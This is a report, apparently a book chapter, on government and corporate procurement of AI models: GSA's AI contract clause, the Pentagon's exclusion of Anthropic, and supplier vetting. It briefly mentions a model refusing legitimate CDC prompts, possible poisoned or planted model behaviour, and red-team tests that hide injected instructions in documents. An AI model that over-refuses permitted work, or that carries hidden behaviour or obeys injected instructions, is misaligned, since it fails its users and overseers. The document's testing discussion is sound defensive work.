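New versions of a model are not always safer, as DeepSeek's V3.1 showed. An agency therefore needs to know when a model changes, which depends on its contract, and then has to repeat its own tests. The repeat test must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the old model made serious omissions in its summaries of 8 out of 400 appeal files, and the new one did so in 16 out of another 400. The rate has doubled, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. If the figures were 40 and 80 out of 2,000 each, chance would be a very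 unlikely explanation. A test of that size requires someone to check 2,000 summaries against the files for each new version.

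## Contract terms on model behaviour, changes and testing

GSA's AI clause (552.239-7001) requires suppliers to tell the government about certain changes to a model. It also lets the government test a model and stop using it, and these terms apply wherever the model comes from. The March 2026 draft covered all AI. The June draft and the final text, in effect since 19 October, cover only large language models, so they would not apply to a scoring tool like COMPAS.

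### Which contracts contain the clause

The final GSA clause covers government purchases of chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies only if a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

The June draft applied whenever a language model would process government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group for federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contracting officers would add the clause to broad contracts as a precaution. It wanted officers to document first that the contract involved such processing. GSA instead made the clause "self-deleting". An officer can include it, but it does not apply if the contractor uses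 language models only internally, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's language-model features. The contractor, rather than the officer, must therefore judge whether the clause applies.

The June draft also exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The coalition asked GSA to widen that exemption to business software with AI assistants. According to Will, the final text instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. An office suite that summarises appeal files could therefore come under the clause, even though M-25-22 excludes common products with AI embedded in them.

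GSA's contracting officers have had to include the clause in new solicitations since 19 October. They may also add it to an existing contract, but must normally give the supplier something of value in return.

The clause may not yet be in many of GSA's schedule contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedule on 6 November 2026, in an update called Refresh 34. It had first planned to add it in Refresh 31, then postponed it to Refresh 32, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Even if a refresh happens on time, it does not change every contract at once, because existing suppliers have to accept a "mass modification" from GSA. If a supplier fails to accept one, the next modification includes the missed changes.

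GSA issued the clause as a deviation because it is rewriting all its purchasing regulations that way. An April 2025 executive order required agencies to cut their procurement rules back to essentials. Koses (2026) explained in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that GSA would change each part by deviation first, then hold a formal rulemaking with full public comment. GSA later added the AI clause to the same memo. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, so the clause could stay in force for years without a rulemaking.

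The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing in part that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. The clause formally governs only contracts that GSA writes. But Alston & Bird, another law firm, noted that GSA meant it for contracts that the whole government uses, so its practical reach is close to what Palantir described.

### What the main terms do

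| Term | What triggers it | Evidence it produces | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts at factual answers | Nothing; it applies throughout the contract | The supplier's documents and testing methods, on request | Treat a lack of effort as a breach |
| Government testing | The government's decision | Scores for the product as staff use it | Suspend the model or press for repairs |
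| Suspension | The government's decision | None | Stop using the model at any time |
| Access to a successor model | A plan to discontinue or replace a model | The agency's own comparison of the two models | Prepare for the change, or look for another product |
| Notice within seven days | The supplier identifies a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | A description of the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm found | Test again or suspend |
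| Notice within 72 hours | A material violation of the clause | The contractor's report of its own violation | Suspend, or consider ending the contract |
| Precedence | A conflict with the supplier's own terms | None | Rely on the clause |
| Flow-down | A subcontractor works on the model and handles government data | Subcontractors' attestations and records of the contractor's checks | Hold the main contractor responsible |
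| Removal costs | Termination for cause | None | Recover up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

### Effort and accuracy

The March draft required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two Unbiased AI Principles, including the one against "ideological dogmas". The later version drops most of that language and requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users ask for facts.

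A duty of effort concerns the supplier's work more than its results. If the benefits agency's summariser leaves out decisive medical evidence in 4% of files, the supplier may still have complied, provided it designed and tested the model with reasonable care. A supplier that tested nothing could be in breach even with an error rate of 1%. An agency that needs a maximum error rate has to negotiate one separately.

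The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is worded more strictly. It has its own "must", so "reasonable efforts" may not apply to it. On that reading, a supplier would breach the clause whenever its model sounded sure about something doubtful, which no developer could promise to prevent.

Four civil-society groups (EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn) had made the Unbiased AI Principles one of their main objections in a joint letter. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the final text, including that of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who said the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement had been. But the executive order still binds agencies, and suppliers must still hand over documents about the principles on request.

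Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the wording on objectivity to put political pressure on a supplier, though less easily than before. That seems right, because a supplier accused of making too little effort can show what it did, but would previously have struggled to prove that its model contained no dogma.

### Testing and suspension

The right to test can produce better evidence than any other term in the clause. The government may run automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that these tests assess the system as deployed and configured for its users. They therefore cover the filters, the standing instructions and any reseller additions, which a test of the developer's bare model would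 miss.

GSA's March draft also let the government keep its questions and methods secret. Under that draft, suppliers "must provide" the tools for automated testing, but the final text requires only their best efforts to do so.

This term allows agencies to test but does not require them to. Automated testing needs answers that a computer can score, so the right to test is of little use for the summariser until the agency has had experts read a set of old appeal files and mark the evidence that each summary must include.

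Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not explain. She worries that officials could label any content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. GSA could address much of this concern by publishing its scoring rules and keeping only the questions secret.

The March and June drafts let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The government's right is now broader, and it can suspend a model "at any time", without a failed test. This protects claimants, because an agency that suspects its summariser is omitting evidence can stop using it immediately. But the terms set no condition for the supplier to meet before the agency resumes use, and an official could also suspend a model over a political dispute.

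### When the model changes

The terms on model changes are close to those in the March draft. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency side-by-side access to the old and new models. This access must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Developers number their own releases, so a supplier may have some say in which period applies.

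Both 15 and 30 days are short for a thorough test. If checking one summary against its file takes 20 minutes, checking 2,000 takes about 670 hours. That would occupy four people full-time for 30 calendar days, which contain roughly 21 working days, or eight people for 15 calendar days. An agency with two technical staff would have to check fewer summaries and accept a less certain answer.

Many contractors do not decide when a model is retired. If the developer decides, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the developer, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a real example given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November. A contractor that told its agency on the last permitted day, 7 October, would have left it 54 days,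 which is enough for a 30-day comparison if the agency has its test files ready.

The seven-day notice also covers changes to a model that keeps the same name. The seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so staff may use the altered model for weeks before the agency hears about it.

If the product is an agent, its records can help the agency find out what happened in those weeks. The contractor must provide a summary of the agent's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved and the models that handled each request. The March draft also required a rationale for each choice of model and direct links to every source. The final text requires only what the system already does and records. It says the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the agency should read it as a log of actions.

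### An update that refuses fewer dangerous requests

Suppose the benefits agency buys its summariser from a contractor, which runs it on a developer's hosted model. Examiners complain that the model refuses to summarise files describing overdoses and assaults, so the developer updates it. In the developer's tests, refusals of harmless requests fall from 10% to 2%, but refusals of dangerous requests also fall, from 95% to 80%.

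The developer is the most likely to detect a change, because it has figures from before and after the update. But the duty to give notice begins only when someone identifies the change, and the notice term does not itself require a test after each update. A developer that tested only harmless requests would have nothing to report. This gives developers an incentive to test less carefully, because careful testing finds more problems that they have to report.

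The supplier makes the first judgement on whether the change is material, and "materially" has no numerical threshold. The model now answers 200 of every 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 50, four times as many, though the change may sound modest when stated as a fall of 15 percentage points. The developer could also argue that the change does not matter to this customer because benefits examiners hardly ever make dangerous requests.

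The developer's computers process the appeal files, so the developer counts as a subcontractor and the clause applies to it too. The developer tells the contractor about a change, and the contractor tells the government. If each company takes seven days, the agency could learn of the change after two weeks. The contractor can avoid this by setting a shorter deadline in its agreement with the developer. The notice also has to reach the people who run the summariser, since a contracting officer may not know what the figures mean for their work.

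If the contractor misses the reporting deadline, that may be a material violation, which the contractor itself must report to the contracting officer within 72 hours. If it stays silent, only the agency's tests could catch the failure, and only if they include enough requests. A test with 20 dangerous requests would be too small, because the agency would expect about 19 refusals before the update and 16 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

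Once the agency knows, it can suspend the summariser, run further tests or ask for the old version back. It might not get the 30-day comparison, because the developer could call the change an update rather than a replacement. A supplier that gives full notice on time has met the notice requirement. The published terms set no minimum refusal rate, so weakening a model's safeguards is not necessarily a breach.

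### Contractors that do not control the model

The clause overrides any of the contractor's policies, terms of service or click-through agreements that conflict with it. This can make safety testing easier, because a supplier's terms may forbid users to try to get around its safeguards, which testers have to do. The March draft went much further and barred the model from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which is close to the wording at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. PSC welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft.

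Overriding the contractor's terms does not bind the developer that the contractor buys from. The coalition said that most contractors use or integrate models that other companies run, so they cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading content, or force the developer to disclose intermediate steps. It asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate. Palantir objected on similar grounds, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for every aspect of someone else's model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

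*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June terms had to flow down through the entire supply chain, even to companies with no part in the main contract. Nvidia argued that this would shut open-weight developers out of government contracts. Microsoft also raised concerns about third-party and open-source models.

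In response, GSA dropped the separate definitions of developer, service provider, integrator and operator, and made the clause's flow-down to subcontractors depend on whether they handle government data. This addresses Nvidia's concerns better than Palantir's, because the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause. To prove compliance, the contractor uses its subcontractors' attestations and its own records of how it vetted them.

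Contractors cannot inspect a developer's model, as they say, but they do choose which developer to buy from. If they were not responsible, the agency might have nobody to hold to the terms. A large contractor can make a developer's cooperation a condition of the deal, but a small reseller probably can't. PSC warned that the compliance burden could fall disproportionately on some companies.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had argued more broadly about the March draft that heavy burdens drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". This could happen if the companies with the safest products left, but the firms most likely to leave may equally be those that cannot show how they test. PSC asked for a phased start, but GSA made the clause compulsory for new solicitations three weeks after issuing it. The Alliance for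 Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but said that parts of it could still keep technology companies out.

### Paying to remove a model

Under the March draft, a supplier that lost its contract for breaching the Unbiased AI Principles owed the agency reasonable "decommissioning" costs, with no upper limit. The June draft added a cap and, according to Crowell & Moring, required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order.

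On a $400,000 order, the supplier would owe at most $100,000. If moving the appeal files to another product and retraining the examiners cost $150,000, the agency would pay the remaining $50,000. The cap works worst for agencies when the product is nearly free. If the clause had applied to an agency's $1 order for ChatGPT Enterprise, the supplier's liability would have been capped at 25 cents, even though the low price would not have reduced the cost of moving thousands of staff to a new tool.

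### The EU's model clauses

The European Union has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Procurement specialists drafted them with the European Commission's support, building on the city of Amsterdam's terms, and revised them in March 2025. They are voluntary, whereas GSA's officers must include the GSA clause where it applies. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for others. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, so an agency buying the summariser in Europe might well need the full version.

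The full version requires more of the supplier before delivery. The supplier must set up a risk management process, test the system against its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and give the buyer technical documentation. The parties also fill in annexes, including one on accuracy levels. In that annex, a buyer could specify that the summariser may omit decisive evidence in no more than 1% of test files, and a supplier that missed this target would be in breach however hard it had tried. A buyer that fills in the annex vaguely loses most of this advantage.

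The same annexes would apply to the update that refuses fewer dangerous requests. If they set a minimum refusal rate of 90%, the developer's new figure of 80% would breach the contract, and the supplier would have to correct the model as well as tell the buyer. The European clauses also require the supplier to help the public body explain to an affected person how the system reached its result. GSA's summary of recorded actions, by contrast, goes to the government, and a claimant may never see it.

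GSA's clause gives the buyer more power over a running product than the European clauses do. The European clauses provide for audits, but GSA's officials can run their own automated tests on the live system and suspend it without giving a reason. The European clauses leave payment, liability and governing law to the main contract they accompany, so a European buyer that wants a supplier to pay for removing a failed model has to negotiate that term itself.

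## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over usage limits

AI suppliers also set usage limits, which are contractual or technical restrictions on what customers may do with their models. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop two of these limits. Much of the public record is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic on most points. A month after her ruling, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion, which the Pentagon had imposed at the same time as the first.

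### From the 2025 contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025. In July the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

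In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

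Under such a term, only the law restricts what the buyer does with the model, so the contract allows any kind of surveillance that Congress has not banned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake would be.

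Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

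### The designations and who followed them

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

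The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, approved a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth formally made the designation the next day under two statutes. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defence contracts.

Several civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. GSA immediately suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. A State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude, and part of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. The government's record does not show that any of these agencies had found a supply-chain problem with Claude.

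Hegseth's post applied to far more than government work. It would have forbidden a consulting firm with a Pentagon contract to use Claude in its Madrid office for a Spanish client. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order, but companies had to react before then. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. In forecasts prepared for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

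### Two exclusion powers

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and applies to the military. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the same 2018 Act as the government-wide exclusion orders, but it lets the head of a single agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | An "adversary" | Any person |
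| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the exclusion covers | Technology for national-security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command | Information technology more generally |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
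| Supplier's chance to respond first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes also require the agency to notify Congress. Under Section 3252, the Pentagon must explain in that notice which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work.

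A supplier can challenge a Section 4713 exclusion by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no such special route, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California. As a result, two courts judged much the same decision.

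On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion, so contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts. According to MeriTalk, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

### The California ruling

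By the time Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, the government had given up much of its technical case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

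The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in the future. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so the only remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by hostile parties, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the statute's procedures. Its record did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after suing, so it could not correct the mistake about remote access beforehand.

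Lin's finding on free speech is more open to dispute. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it had kept negotiating after the public statements.

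On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the negotiations, saying that the two sides were "very close here". Lin took this as evidence that the security reasons were a pretext. A more innocent explanation is that the contract terms had created the risk, so a new contract would have removed it. But the government undercut that explanation in court by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If officials believed that in March, it is hard to see why they wanted a deal.

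Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk under Section 4713 requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that it did, because Congress had written the law to stop hostile states and other bad actors.

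Katsas disagreed, relying on the ordinary meaning of the statute's verbs. He wrote that the answer depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, quotes him defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a supplier that controls what its product may do, and so refuses some uses, can be a supply-chain risk even if it acts openly and for good reasons.

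The majority gave the Pentagon's judgement "more deference" because the question involved national security, and found ample support for the department's conclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the Act or the Constitution. On free speech, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, which is the opposite of what Lin found.

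Henderson had signalled her view at the hearing in May, saying "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Her dissent applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, and also drew on the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

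She also said that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A law about hidden dangers would then apply most clearly to suppliers that state their terms openly.

The statute's wording partly supports both sides. "Any person" and "extract data" do not imply hostility, which helps the majority. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest hostility, and readers normally take "otherwise manipulate", at the end of such a list, to mean acts of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

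The majority's reading is too broad, which is a bigger problem than its choice of dictionary. Suppose a company licenses mapping software to the Pentagon for 500 users and blocks the 501st. It has controlled the product's operation and declined to allow a use. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But if judges also defer to the Secretary on those findings, the statute does little to distinguish a saboteur from a supplier with an ordinary licence.

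The ruling also allowed the Pentagon to act before hearing from Anthropic. On 18 August the same appeals court had decided that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases, and Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the exclusion the court upheld was immediate and based on urgent grounds. Yet the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. That may show only how much it depended on Claude, but if it could wait six months, it could probably have given Anthropic the 30 days to reply.

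### Rehearing and renewed federal use

After the two rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin ruled against the president's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott. The consulting firm can use Claude for its Spanish client but not for its Pentagon contract. Keeping the two projects separate may take more effort than using Claude is worth. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. An exclusion can therefore affect private purchases that it does not legally cover.

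On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse still expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November, which suggests that the two sides had not settled it.

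Parts of the government had meanwhile returned to Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and the White House discussed working with the company. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos around that time. This does not prove that the designation was insincere, because a department can need a product from a supplier it distrusts. But it does make it harder to believe that nothing less than exclusion would have worked.

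### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

A commander has to know before an operation what a tool will do. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer waiting for the company's answer would reasonably call that a veto. Michael's office also cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the military used a different version, but the incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work.

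The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, that elected leaders and their appointees should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, which he says creates uncertainty in operations.

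The government's argument about trust is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that the government's lawyers told a hearing in July that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. Tests can indeed miss planted behaviour. But the case against Kaspersky rested on its exposure to Russian law, whereas the evidence against Anthropic was its negotiating position, its statements to the press and an executive's question about a military operation. This is weak evidence of sabotage, because a company planning it would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

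Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about where its product fails, like the one the drone supplier gave its city customer. But Anthropic prohibited the use instead of leaving the decision to the buyer, as a warning would. Its limit on surveillance also rested partly on the company's values, which a buyer does not have to share.

Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could refuse these terms and buy from someone else, but they disagreed about whether it could go further. The government argued that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of products supplied by other contractors. Lin replied that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might count as one.

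A contract term that kept Claude out of particular military systems would have addressed the problem more narrowly. NSPM-11 later allowed agencies to use contract clauses to guard against a similar danger, that a supplier might disable a model. The Pentagon had good reason to reject Anthropic's limits, but it never publicly explained why doing so required a power designed to counter sabotage.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of the conditions the company placed on the use of Claude, rather than the company's nationality or the model's security. Anthropic is American, the Pentagon had cleared it to work on classified projects, and the government did not show that Claude had failed a security test.

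### What other suppliers can learn

Other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information later published. Amodei runs a rival company and wrote the memo on the day Anthropic's deal collapsed, so his memo is weak evidence of what the layer does.

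If such a layer blocks requests, it could protect people better than Anthropic's clause did, because Anthropic had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon kept its promise. It would also fit the D.C. Circuit's definition more closely, because a filter that stops the model from answering a lawful request "denies" a function directly, while Anthropic's clause could not stop anything by itself. A supplier that adds a filter is therefore safe from exclusion only as long as the Pentagon accepts the filter.

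Suppliers that want to sell to the Pentagon therefore have a reason to accept the standard term and put their concerns in the documentation instead. A developer could report, for example, that its model misidentified 3 in every 100 targets in testing, and let the military decide whether to use it. The military would get useful safety evidence, but nothing would stop it from using the model anyway.

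Suppliers may also decide to write down less. Michael's memo cited the executive's question about the operation as a sign of hostility, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. All of them had a stake in the outcome, and the court had no measure of how many people stayed silent. Still, an engineer who suspects that a model is failing in the field now has a reason to hesitate before asking how the military is using it.

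A company's ability to refuse a customer's demands also depends on its other customers. The government told the court that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the designation. Lin answered that her injunction had been protecting the company for most of that time. Even so, a developer with a large private business can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, while a small company that sells mainly to the military probably cannot.

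## How companies decide which models staff may use

A private company can reject a supplier far more easily than the Pentagon can, because it needs no statutory power and rarely has to give reasons. Most large companies still run some kind of review before staff may use an AI model, and the steps tend to be similar from one company to another.

### One request at a bank

Suppose the complaints team at a large bank wants to use a hosted model to summarise customers' letters and phone calls. The team files a request that describes the purpose, the data and the people affected, and risk staff use the request to decide how thorough the review should be. The team may therefore get a lighter review if it calls the tool "drafting support" rather than "complaint handling".

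The supplier then fills in a questionnaire, often with hundreds of questions about encryption, staff access and subcontractors, and usually some about AI. Security staff read the supplier's audit reports. Privacy staff ask where the data goes, how long the supplier keeps it and whether the supplier trains models on it. Lawyers negotiate liability, data use and notice of changes. The bank can complete all these checks without testing how the model summarises complaints.

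The trial is normally the first time anyone at the bank looks at the model's answers. In a weak trial, 20 volunteers use the tool for a month and report whether it saved them time. They may miss omissions because they read the summary instead of the complaint letter. In a better trial, specialists take a few hundred old complaints and list the facts that each summary must contain. Testers also hide instructions in some of the letters to see whether the model follows them.

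If the trial goes well, the bank puts the product on its approved list, perhaps with conditions on which data staff may enter. It may also block other chatbots' websites on its network. Some companies send all requests through an internal gateway that offers only approved models and keeps a log. Blocking DeepSeek's website does not stop a programmer from downloading the model's weights from another site, or an employee from using the chatbot on their own phone.

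At renewal, typically once a year, the bank collects new audit reports and reviews the price. Unless it also repeats the trial, nobody examines the model's behaviour at this stage, even if the supplier has replaced the model several times since the first review.

### What the certificates cover

Suppliers often answer a questionnaire by sending certificates. The table compares four common forms of evidence.

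| Evidence | What it covers | Who checks it | Does anyone test the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The supplier's security controls and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | An accounting firm that the supplier pays | Not as a rule |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing AI risks | A certification body that the supplier pays | No, though the auditor checks that the supplier has a process for assessing risks |
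| Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire | The supplier's answers about a list of AI security and governance controls | Nobody outside, at the basic level | No, though it includes questions about how the supplier tests |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent | An outside auditor and technical testers | Yes, at least every quarter |

Under SOC 2, an American accounting standard, a Type 1 report describes a supplier's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A team that uses a model to summarize complaints could learn from a Type 2 report that the supplier promptly closes former employees' accounts, but not that the model leaves allegations of fraud out of its summaries. The supplier also decides which of its systems the audit covers, so a buyer has to check that the AI product is one of them.

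ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard from 2023, requires certified companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects, and keep improving their procedures. It sets no maximum error rate, so two certified suppliers can sell models of very different quality.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, based its questionnaire on a 2025 list of 243 control objectives. Suppliers are easier to compare when they all answer the same questions, but their answers have the same weaknesses as any other self-reported information.

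AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, comes closest to providing evidence about behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or follow an attacker's instructions. An insurer has a reason to want strict tests because it pays when a certified agent fails, a reason TRUSTe did not have when it certified websites. However, suppliers also pay for certification, and the scheme is too new to have much of a claims record. A buyer still has to check whether the tested agent was set up like its own.

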